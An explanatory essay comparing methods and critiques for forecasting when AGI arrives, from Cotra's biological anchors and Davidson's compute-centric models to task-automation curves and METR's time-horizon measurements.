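Such systems are already helping. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's staff estimated their coding speedup at 1.25 times in one survey and 4 times in another seven months later. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that AI had made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive, and calculated that this factor would reach 20 in 2028 if the trend continued. They think that would be enough to make AI progress noticeably faster.

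Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller amount. If coding is half of a researcher's job, making it ten times faster less than doubles her output, because the other half takes as long as before. Much of the rest is choosing experiments and waiting for them to run, and the length of the wait depends on computing power. Automated researchers would compete with human researchers and customers for the same scarce chips.

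The dispute over "this decade or bust" is therefore largely about how much AI research can achieve without more compute. If automated research could keep effective compute growing at its present rate, the worked example's 90% point would fall in 2035. If algorithmic progress slows along with the growth in chips, it would fall in 2047. 80,000 Hours gives about 40% to transformative effects in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that reaches them before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including decades of delay. It warns that these figures can move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day".

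## The biological anchors forecast of the compute AGI needs

Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used evidence from biology to choose the range of possible difficulties, which mattered most in the worked example. We know roughly how big a human brain is and how long it takes to mature, and we can crudely estimate the computation that went into evolving it. Each of these suggests an amount of compute that a machine might need.

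In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) combined six such comparisons, which she calls anchors, into one difficulty distribution. TAI is transformative AI, which she defines as a system that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. This definition doesn't require AGI, but she thought a single model with that much impact would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extends her framework to forecast AGI.

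Difficulty here means the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms. Cotra accounts for later algorithmic improvements separately, as a steady reduction in that amount.

### Networks the size of a brain

Cotra gives most of the weight to three anchors that assume a neural network somewhat more powerful than the brain. The compute to train it is

F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations the network performs per *subjective second*, the amount of experience a person has in a second. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of data points the network must learn from, and H is the number of subjective seconds each data point takes.

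She estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and multiplies by ten because she expects machine designs to be less efficient than evolved ones. Judging by the networks of 2020, one that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. Her reading of how existing networks learn gives K ≈ 1,700 and α ≈ 0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. If each takes one subjective second, training takes about 10^31 FLOP. If each takes a year, it takes about 2 × 10^38. (Her published medians differ a little from these products because she uses a wide distribution for every input.)

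The choice of H can therefore change the compute estimate by more than seven orders of magnitude, and Cotra says it is her biggest source of uncertainty. She calls H the *effective horizon length*, meaning how much experience it takes to tell which of two similar models is better at the task. About a second is enough when the task is predicting the next word of a text. For the ability to learn new skills, natural selection may have needed a whole generation, so she treats a horizon of months or years as the naive default.

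Cotra also gives several reasons why a shorter horizon might be enough. People can reward a step that usually leads to a good result without waiting for the result, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. Skills that a model learns on short problems may also carry over to long ones. For instance, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, a fraction of the length of a game. Cotra therefore divides the range of possible horizons into three parts: short (a second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to 12 days) and long (12 days to 32 years).

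### A lifetime, a genome and evolution

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raises the median by three orders of magnitude, partly because AI learns from far more data than people do. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of text and still couldn't do most language-based jobs.

For the genome anchor, Cotra keeps the brain-sized F and the long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut. She doubts this because a mouse's genome is about as big as ours. If genome size determined the cost, a few million dollars should have been enough to train a model that learns a new video game as fast as a person, but nobody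 had built one.

The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons evolved, about 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumes that 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second, the figure for a nematode worm. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
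| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10^28 rather than 10^27 because Cotra had already adjusted for the failure of past efforts. She ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used to train DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, and made values between 10^23 and 10^27 less likely. Her adjustment went beyond the compute already tried because AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and she reasoned that companies would have spent far more if a somewhat larger run could transform the economy. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the others.

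Cotra's weights on the anchors are judgements. She was 80% confident that the long-horizon compute would be enough, but said she could see how someone might put that nearer to a third. The median of her whole mixture is roughly 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP. Davidson's log-uniform model, which spreads probability evenly across the orders of magnitude between two ends, has nearly the same median, at 10^33.5 FLOP. The anchors are therefore most useful for setting the ends of the range.

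*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* presents a 2020 review in which David Roodman criticised the "ecumenical" approach of combining the anchors in a mixture. If two bell curves describe the same quantity, the usual Bayesian method is to multiply them, which gives a narrower curve. For example, if two estimates are centred on 10^31 and 10^35, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, multiplying them gives a standard deviation of 1.4 orders, while mixing them equally gives 2.8. Multiplication would be right if the anchors were independent measurements. But Cotra treats them as rival hypotheses, and most of them share the same estimate of the brain's computing power, so a mixture seems the better choice.

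### From required compute to 2052

To get dates, Cotra forecast how fast the price of compute would fall, how much someone would spend on a single training run, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the compute required. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the mixture gives to compute requirements somebody could afford to meet by that year. She assumed that if the requirement was above the evolution anchor, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

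Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the writer Scott Alexander, reports the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 later in 2022.

When Cotra released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that many of its inputs were not settled. The weakest part was her estimate of algorithmic progress. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, in a passage reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Her main source was the ImageNet study that Davidson also used, in which the compute needed halved every 16 months. She slowed this to a halving every two to three and a half years, because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not yet at transformative AI. She also capped the total gain by 2100, at a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon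 anchor.

### Growth since 2020

Effective compute has grown much faster than that. In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander says it grew 10.7 times a year and that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6 times. The 3.6 is approximate, since he gives the same number for the growth of physical compute alone. He relies on *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025), which compares growth of about 12 times a year in Epoch AI's data with about 2.5 times in Davidson's model.

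Alexander says that the forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, and that most of the error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of by the predicted 30%. Over five years, threefold annual growth multiplies effective compute by 243, compared with less than four for 30% growth. At the faster rate, algorithms would take just over six years, or until about now, to make the thousandfold gain that Cotra allowed for the rest of the century.

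Her caution about benchmarks explains only part of the mistake. Even without it, a halving every 16 months would have meant growth of just 68% a year. Alexander's explanation is that matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task and researchers had already found most of the improvements for it, while gains at the frontier of AI were much larger.

A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. The middle of Cotra's mixture is about eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. At 3.6 times a year, closing that gap takes 20 years, and the slowdowns and caps in her model push the date later. At 10.7 times a year with no caps, it takes less than eleven years, which gives a median of 2031 with the same anchors.

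Crox did the exercise properly with Davidson's 2023 model, which adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. He reports when AI could do all the tasks in the economy:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of about 2030 is the mean of several scenarios, which range from 2026 to 2035. Epoch AI's numbers bring the date forward by only about five years, though Alexander writes as if they alone produced it. The rest of the shift comes from cutting the required compute from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Crox justifies the cut by estimating that the AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and by accepting Davidson's judgement that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more compute. The 2.5% figure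 is a guess with a range of 1% to 10%, and Crox says a value outside that range would change the forecast substantially.

### The requirement itself is still untested

Epoch AI's data can show that Cotra was wrong about the growth of inputs, but not whether she was wrong about how much compute transformative AI needs. The only evidence about that requirement is how much compute training runs have used without producing transformative AI.

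If algorithms improved threefold a year for the five years to 2025, the Grok 4 training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is above the median of the lifetime anchor, which had only 5% of the weight, and two orders of magnitude below the median of the short-horizon anchor. Six years of rapid growth have therefore ruled out only a small part of the distribution. If the largest runs have stayed on trend since Grok 4, they will pass the short-horizon median in 2027. If runs beyond that point fail to produce AGI, this would start to count against the short-horizon anchor, which had a fifth of the weight.

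Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out. He cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which had passed seconds and minutes and were approaching a day by early 2026, without AGI having arrived. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can do, while Cotra's horizon describes the feedback it needs in training. If models trained mostly to predict the next word can now do hours of work, short-horizon training has achieved more than she expected, which makes the anchor more plausible.

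### Do the anchors carry any information?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in an essay, calling it "the trick that never works" in the title. He argued that people had been deriving dates for AGI from biology for decades without success. Open Philanthropy's defence, in Alexander's paraphrase, is that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if used years earlier. Yudkowsky replies that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

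A critic of Alexander's retrospective argued in 2026 that the computation inside individual nematodes has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that a method which includes it is detached from reality. Averaging several numbers helps when each is a noisy measurement of the right quantity, but not when all of them are unrelated to it.

Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the medium-horizon anchor. That holds for the median but not for the 10% chance by 2031, which came largely from the anchors that require the least compute. This matters because people now argue about early dates.

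David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment that Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* singled out, made a more precise version of the objection. Cotra estimated how far machine designs lag behind the brain partly by comparing other technologies with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have come out nearly the same 20 years earlier or later, so they can't show how much compute the algorithms of 2020 would need. Her forecast depends on having a requirement for a particular year, because it lowers the requirement from then on as algorithms improve. If the same estimate had described the algorithms of 2000, and the requirement had halved every two years since, it would have been a thousand times lower by 2020.

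This seems to be the most damaging criticism of the brain comparison, though it doesn't apply to other parts of the calculation. Cotra based the number of parameters and the amount of data on the neural networks of her time, so those estimates would have been different in 2000.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended the report. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he says that most of Yudkowsky's critique attacks assumptions about how AI will develop that Cotra explicitly does not make. His Cold Takes essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that the method can usefully set limits on the date even if it can't pinpoint it. The later limit has held up well. It is hard to see why training would need more computation than all of evolution, given that natural selection worked with noisy signals and far larger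 populations than necessary. The earlier limit has done badly, since Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast that Alexander considers typical in 2026.

### Would a new paradigm make the calculation irrelevant?

Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that could not sensibly be treated as more efficient versions of the old ones. Nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 by spending more on the methods of the time, but by 1920 building one was routine. He added that if deep learning would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, people would probably find something better first, so AGI should come sooner than Cotra thought, whether through deep learning or its replacement.

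Alexander concluded in 2026 that no such replacement had appeared. More compute had kept producing better models in a fairly predictable way. He thinks Yudkowsky was right about the direction because deep learning itself succeeded early.

His critics pointed to *test-time compute*, letting a model reason at length before it answers, which spread in 2024. One of them estimated that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. On this view, a large part of recent progress came from something Cotra's model does not measure. Another commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it gives a one-off gain worth perhaps two years of progress.

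One can defend the framework by counting test-time compute as an improvement in algorithms. But "effective compute" then includes whatever made AI better, so no discovery could be evidence against the claim that compute drives progress. A fair test would measure the growth of effective compute on one set of tasks and check whether it predicts performance on another.

It is also too early to say whether Cotra or Yudkowsky was right. AGI in Davidson's sense has not arrived, and as of 2026 Cotra's median date of 2052 can't yet be judged. Yudkowsky gave few numbers apart from an even-odds bet on 2030, which he did not mean entirely seriously. Cotra's growth rates have proved wrong, and most forecasters now expect AGI earlier than she did, but neither fact establishes when it will arrive.

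### One or two inputs decide the result

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that Cotra's long report rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any finite amount becomes affordable, even enough to rerun evolution. The biology then matters less than it seems to. With growth of 3.6 times a year, a thousandfold error in the compute requirement shifts the forecast date by five or six years, while the error in the growth rate shifted it by about nine.

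Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that it is still useful to work out what follows from them. But he thinks Nostalgebraist was right that one or two poorly supported inputs determined the result. Nostalgebraist had also mentioned in passing that the number for algorithmic progress, too, was based on a single paper.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* adds that Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, about those last three inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their answers differed substantially from Cotra's and substantially changed the model's dates.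 The organisers did not ask about the compute requirement, so the tournament, like Epoch AI's data, tested only the assumptions about prices, algorithms and spending.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, found a technical fault behind the overconfidence. Cotra used a wide distribution for the compute requirement but single values for inputs such as the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. Her model therefore let transformative AI come early only if it turned out to need little compute, and left out the possibility that effective compute would grow faster than she expected.

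Growth of 10.7 times a year would have reached the middle of her mixture by 2031. If she had given that growth a one-in-four chance, her probability for 2031 would have been three quarters of 10% plus a quarter of 50%, or 20%, double what she published. Her median would have moved much less. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, though he had two more years of data.

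Another of Alexander's critics suspected that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander doubts it, because she had little choice of inputs when only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. The critic replied that she did have other choices, since she listed about five changes when she shortened her forecast in 2022, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Nobody can know what she would have done, but one forecaster recalls going through her spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to the value he believed, and getting a median of around 2030.

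## AGI as many tasks or steps of differing difficulty

Cotra's forecast estimates the compute needed to train one transformative model and treats all of that model's abilities as arriving at once. AGI in Davidson's sense has to do virtually all mental work, and AI might master law, teaching and mathematics many years apart. Some forecasting models therefore require several separate achievements and date AGI to when the last one occurs. Others give each task its own difficulty and calculate what share of the tasks AI can do as effective compute grows.

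### Several achievements instead of one

In his 2021 report, Davidson tried splitting AGI into separate goals, such as human-level vision, planning and social skills. He gave each goal its own prior, the same kind he had used for AGI as a whole, and multiplied the chances of reaching each goal to get the chance of AGI. Adding goals would lower that chance, so he raised the first-trial probability of each goal until the chance of AGI in the first hundred years was back at 25%.

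With two goals, that takes a first-trial probability of about 1/100 for each. The chance of AGI in the first year then falls from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 10,000, which answers the complaint that his simple model makes 1957 the likeliest year of all. The probability that leaves the early years moves to later ones, so by 2020 having more goals makes AGI slightly *more* likely:

| Number of goals | Chance of AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
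|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 6.9% | 4.5% |

The last column extends his calculation by six years and assumes no AGI by the end of 2026.

He also simulated a version in which the steps must be completed in order, at most one a year. With ten steps, early success is even less likely, and the annual chance of success takes about 50 years to exceed the simple model's. After that, the two models' annual chances stay within a factor of about two of each other.

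They agree because Davidson deliberately takes into account only that AGI is unfinished, not how much of it is left. In the two-goal case, someone at the end of 2020 should have given a 44% chance that neither goal had been reached and a 56% chance that one had. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 8.9% if one goal was left and 0.8% if both were. Davidson's 5.4% is roughly the weighted average of these two figures, so a forecaster who was sure that both goals remained would have given AGI about a seventh of the chance he did.

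The goals in these models are also independent, so quick success with one does not make quick success with the next more likely. Davidson calls this fairly unrealistic. Language models have improved at translation, programming and mathematics together, and if all the goals depend on one underlying difficulty, the model reduces to one with a single threshold.

### Ten steps, all of them still to come

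Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI for the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an OpenAI engineer, used the same arithmetic to reach a far lower number. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), they list ten things that must all happen and estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier ones happen.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
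| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| The world massively expands its production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
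| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Their target is harder to reach than AGI as Davidson defines it, because it includes physical work and requires that AI already be doing most human jobs. Leaving out the steps on robots and expanding production raises the estimate to 1.4%. The last five steps don't concern the difficulty of building AGI, but they alone cut the estimate by more than half.

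The lowest figure, 16%, itself comes from a distribution over difficulty. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second and are 80% confident that AGI will need an amount within four orders of magnitude of that. They estimate that today's chips are about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and will gain no more than two. AGI will therefore be cheap enough only if it needs about a thousand times less computation than a brain. A bell curve fitted to their range gives this a 17% chance, close to their figure. But Cotra put the brain at 10^15 FLOP per second. Centering the same curve on her estimate raises the chance to 79% and the final answer from 0.4% to 2%, even with the other nine steps unchanged.

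Critics objected that the method is bound to give a low probability. People who judge ten steps one at a time tend to forget that a single development can make several of them more likely. For example, very efficient algorithms would make AGI cheap to run and would also reduce the number of chip factories it needs. A list of required steps can also leave out other routes to AGI. An AI that was excellent at research but could not yet drive a car might design the missing robots itself.

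Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say that their steps are general enough to cover different routes and that their estimates are properly conditional. For instance, they expect a world on the way to AGI to build chip factories much faster than ours does, but also to run a higher risk of war and regulation. They doubt that AI will greatly speed up hardware progress, because the energy efficiency of chips is already close to physical limits.

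Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so the dispute is about whether anyone can estimate them well. The geometric mean of the factors in the table is 58%, and raising it to 79% would bring the overall probability to 10%. An error of that size is easy to make when judging the eighth step on the assumption that seven unlikely things have already happened. One check is to merge some steps and estimate their combined probability directly. Together, the steps on running costs and production imply a 7% chance that the world could afford to run AGI on a large scale by 2043, given suitable algorithms. Someone who finds that too low has probably underestimated how closely the two steps are connected.

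The much larger difference from Davidson is that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat every step as still to come. Anyone who agrees should expect AGI later than Davidson's models imply, though not necessarily as late as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do.

### A difficulty for every task

When AGI is modeled as a list of required steps, progress doesn't count until the last step is complete. Davidson's later work, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), counts partial progress. It estimates how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do a given share of all cognitive tasks, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI to do 20% of the tasks takes 10^32 FLOP and training it to do 100% takes 10^36. He calls the distance between the two the *effective FLOP gap* and interpolates the requirements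 for shares in between.

The gap of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between weak pieces of evidence:

- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap would take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude.
- People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Extending that relationship a long way suggests about two.
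- If the easy tasks need only short-horizon training, in Cotra's sense, and the hardest need long-horizon training, the gap is more than five.
- Employers often have to reorganise a job before AI can do part of it. AI good enough to make that worthwhile may already be close to doing the whole job, which points to a smaller gap.

He considers a gap of anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The gap also depends on how hard AGI is, since it can't be wider than the distance from today's systems to AGI. If AGI turns out to be easy, the period of partial automation will probably be short too.

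Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, uses a similar rule. If AI can already do a share f₀ of all tasks, full automation takes effective compute T, and the gap is Δ orders of magnitude, then the share it can do with effective compute C is

f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀C − log₁₀T + Δ) / Δ

for any C inside the gap. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore automates the same number of further tasks. This is Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform distribution with a new meaning. He used it for one person's uncertainty about a single threshold, whereas GATE uses it for real differences in difficulty between tasks. A forecaster still needs a separate distribution for her uncertainty about T.

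GATE also lets AI do some tasks that are slightly too hard for it by using more compute when it runs, so the hardest tasks AI can do are the most expensive. Its designers acknowledge that they ignore differences between kinds of work, such as manual and mental, and that new kinds of work may appear. Epoch AI says the model's outputs follow from the chosen assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts.

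### Why the hardest tasks decide the date

Suppose AI research includes 100 equally important tasks that AI can't do at the end of 2026. Two forecasters agree that the easiest 50 need up to 100 times the effective compute of the largest training run so far, with their requirements spread evenly over those two orders of magnitude. One forecaster thinks the requirements for the other 50 are spread over the next two orders of magnitude, so her distribution covers four, the same width as Davidson's gap. The other thinks they are spread over the next six. As in the earlier example, effective compute grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year until the end of 2030 and by 0.3 a year after that.

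| Tasks automated | Narrow distribution | Long-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 50 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 75 | 2029 | 2033 |
| 90 | 2030 | 2039 |
| 100 | 2030 | 2043 |

The two forecasters agree on when AI will do each task up to the fiftieth, but their dates for the last task differ by 13 years. No measurement made before 2028 could show which of them is right, because both expect the same progress until then. People who argue about AGI dates by pointing to what AI can already do may therefore disagree only about tasks that no AI is yet close to doing, not about the evidence.

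The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has to make an assumption about this tail too. Its first goal is an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. This is far short of AGI, since coding is only one kind of mental work. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

share automated = c / (1 + (M/E)^v).

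E is effective compute, M is the effective compute at the midpoint of the curve, and v sets how steeply the curve rises. A low v means that the tasks vary widely in difficulty, with a long tail of hard ones. The ceiling, c, is normally 1.05, and full automation comes when the curve passes 1. If the ceiling were exactly 1, the curve would never reach it. The AI Futures Project considers that unrealistic, because people would then always do some important coding tasks better than AI.

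Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), calls the 105% ceiling "somewhat arbitrary", but the choice matters. If 1/v is 3, which is within the range Kwa considers, going from half of the tasks to all of them takes four orders of magnitude of effective compute with a 105% ceiling and six with a 101% ceiling. Kwa avoids the problem by setting the ceiling at 100% and forecasting when AI will do 99% of AI research and development.

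A logistic curve also makes the hard half of the tasks a mirror image of the easy half, apart from the small effect of the ceiling, so a forecaster can estimate the tail from progress so far. The 2025 version estimated the compute needed for an Automated Coder by extrapolating the length of task AI can complete. The 2026 revision adds two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The programmer method fits the curve to today's speedup and its rate of growth, then reads off where the curve reaches full automation. If the real tail is longer than the mirror image, this method will predict full automation too early, even with good data on programmers.

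Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, provides some direct evidence about the tail. He measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, using 96 tasks that METR had timed. He finds that the share of working hours in tasks above a given length follows a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.31, so each doubling of the task length AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining work.

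His range for α runs from 0.52 to 1.87, which puts that figure between 30% and 73%. Going from half the work to 99% takes 4.3 doublings at his central value and almost eleven at the lowest. METR also chose its tasks to test AI. Research projects that take a person several years are hard to time and score, so a set of test tasks probably has a shorter tail than real research.

Saying that AI either can or can't do a task is also a simplification. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study based on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the labour market, found that success rates rose at a similar pace for short and long tasks. If that pattern holds, the last obstacle to full automation may be getting AI to do many kinds of task correctly almost every time, more than getting it to do a separate group of very hard tasks.

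### How partial automation speeds up research

In the simplest model of how partial automation speeds up research, researchers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If AI does a share f of the work and is never the slowest part, the same people can put 1/(1 − f) times as much effort into each remaining task. Research goes twice as fast when AI does half of the work and ten times as fast when it does 90%.

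Suppose the share of tasks automated, f, would rise steadily from zero to one without help from AI. With a speedup of 1/(1 − f), each small step takes (1 − f) times as long. Because 1 − f averages 1/2 over the whole range, full automation takes half the time. In Davidson's model the speedup can be as large as 1/(1 − f)³, because plentiful AI labour on some tasks partly makes up for scarce human labour on others. At that limit, full automation would take a quarter of the time. His full simulation falls between the two. With his best-guess inputs, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about 12 years without help from AI and about five with it.

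The feedback also makes AGI arrive sooner. With Cotra's compute requirements, Davidson's model gives a median of 2043, ten years earlier than hers, though part of the difference comes from higher spending on training and from using large amounts of compute to run AI. GATE has a second loop through the economy, where automation raises output and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

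Extra labour helps much less if compute for experiments is scarce. In Kwa's model, research output is proportional to labour raised to a power of roughly 0.2. When AI does 90% of the work, each remaining task gets ten times as much labour, but research goes only about 1.6 times as fast.

The choice between these assumptions matters a lot if the tail is long. Suppose automation speeds up algorithmic progress in the example with 100 tasks, but not the supply of chips. Algorithms account for 0.48 of the 1.03 orders of magnitude gained each year until 2030, and for 0.12 of the 0.3 gained each year after that. Strong feedback multiplies the contribution from algorithms by 1/(1 − f), while weak feedback multiplies it by (1/(1 − f))^0.2.

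| | No feedback | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, either distribution | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 100 tasks, narrow distribution | 2030 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 100 tasks, long-tailed distribution | 2043 | 2040 | 2030 |

If solving tasks greatly speeds up research, the long tail of hard tasks adds almost no delay, because research is fastest when the hardest tasks are left. Weak feedback saves only about three years. The strong-feedback estimate is too optimistic even under its own assumptions, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

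Which column is closer to the truth depends on how well researchers can work around the parts of their job that AI can't do. The earlier example, in which making the coding half of a researcher's job ten times faster less than doubled her output, assumes that she needs code and other work in fixed proportions. METR (2026), in a note on how much AI helps researchers at Anthropic, instead makes the common economic assumption that extra code can partly replace other work, in which case the same improvement multiplies output by √10, or about 3.2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two obstacles that faster coding doesn't remove, which are ambiguous goals and the long time it takes to find out whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. The 2026 revision of the AI Futures Model adds another delay, because a company must train a new model before it benefits from better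 algorithms. This made very fast progress less likely in its simulations.

Tadepalli asks whether the feedback could keep accelerating with no new chips or researchers, and finds that it could only if two conditions both hold. AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold everything back, and it must become efficient enough for a fixed number of chips to cover more and more tasks. The first condition requires each doubling of the total research done so far to more than double the most that research could achieve with unlimited AI labour, and the second requires it to more than double the work each chip can do. His central estimates are 3.45 doublings for the first and 1.07 for the second, so the second condition is only just met.

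Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he says the data are too poor to treat that figure as a probability. Knowing the exact length of the tail would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating, while knowing how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45%.

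## Extrapolating trends in what AI can do

Many forecasters prefer to start from what AI can already do. They choose a measure of ability, fit a curve to its growth, decide which value would count as AGI or as a milestone on the way, and read off the date when the curve gets there. If the measure stands at M today and doubles every d months, it reaches a required level L after

d × log₂(L/M) months.

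M and d come from data, but L is a judgement because no AI has reached it. L plays the same role as the difficulty D in the earlier models. Suppose a forecaster thinks L could be anywhere from ten to 10,000 times the present value, with each factor of ten equally likely. If the measure doubles every four months, each factor of ten takes 13 months, so her probability is spread evenly over 40 months, starting just over a year from now. This is Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform distribution with a test score in place of effort. Her range of dates is narrow because growth is fast, even though she knows very little about L.

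### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It expresses an AI's ability as the time a skilled person would need for the tasks the AI can complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI's 50% time horizon. METR uses more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the AI's success rate against task length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

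A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI is usually several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the AI's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

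METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, but growth since 2024 has been faster. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, partly because the new tasks lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones.

The newest values are very imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. She gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for the second figure is 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had very few long tasks and had often guessed how long people take to do them. Since May 2026, METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

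In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

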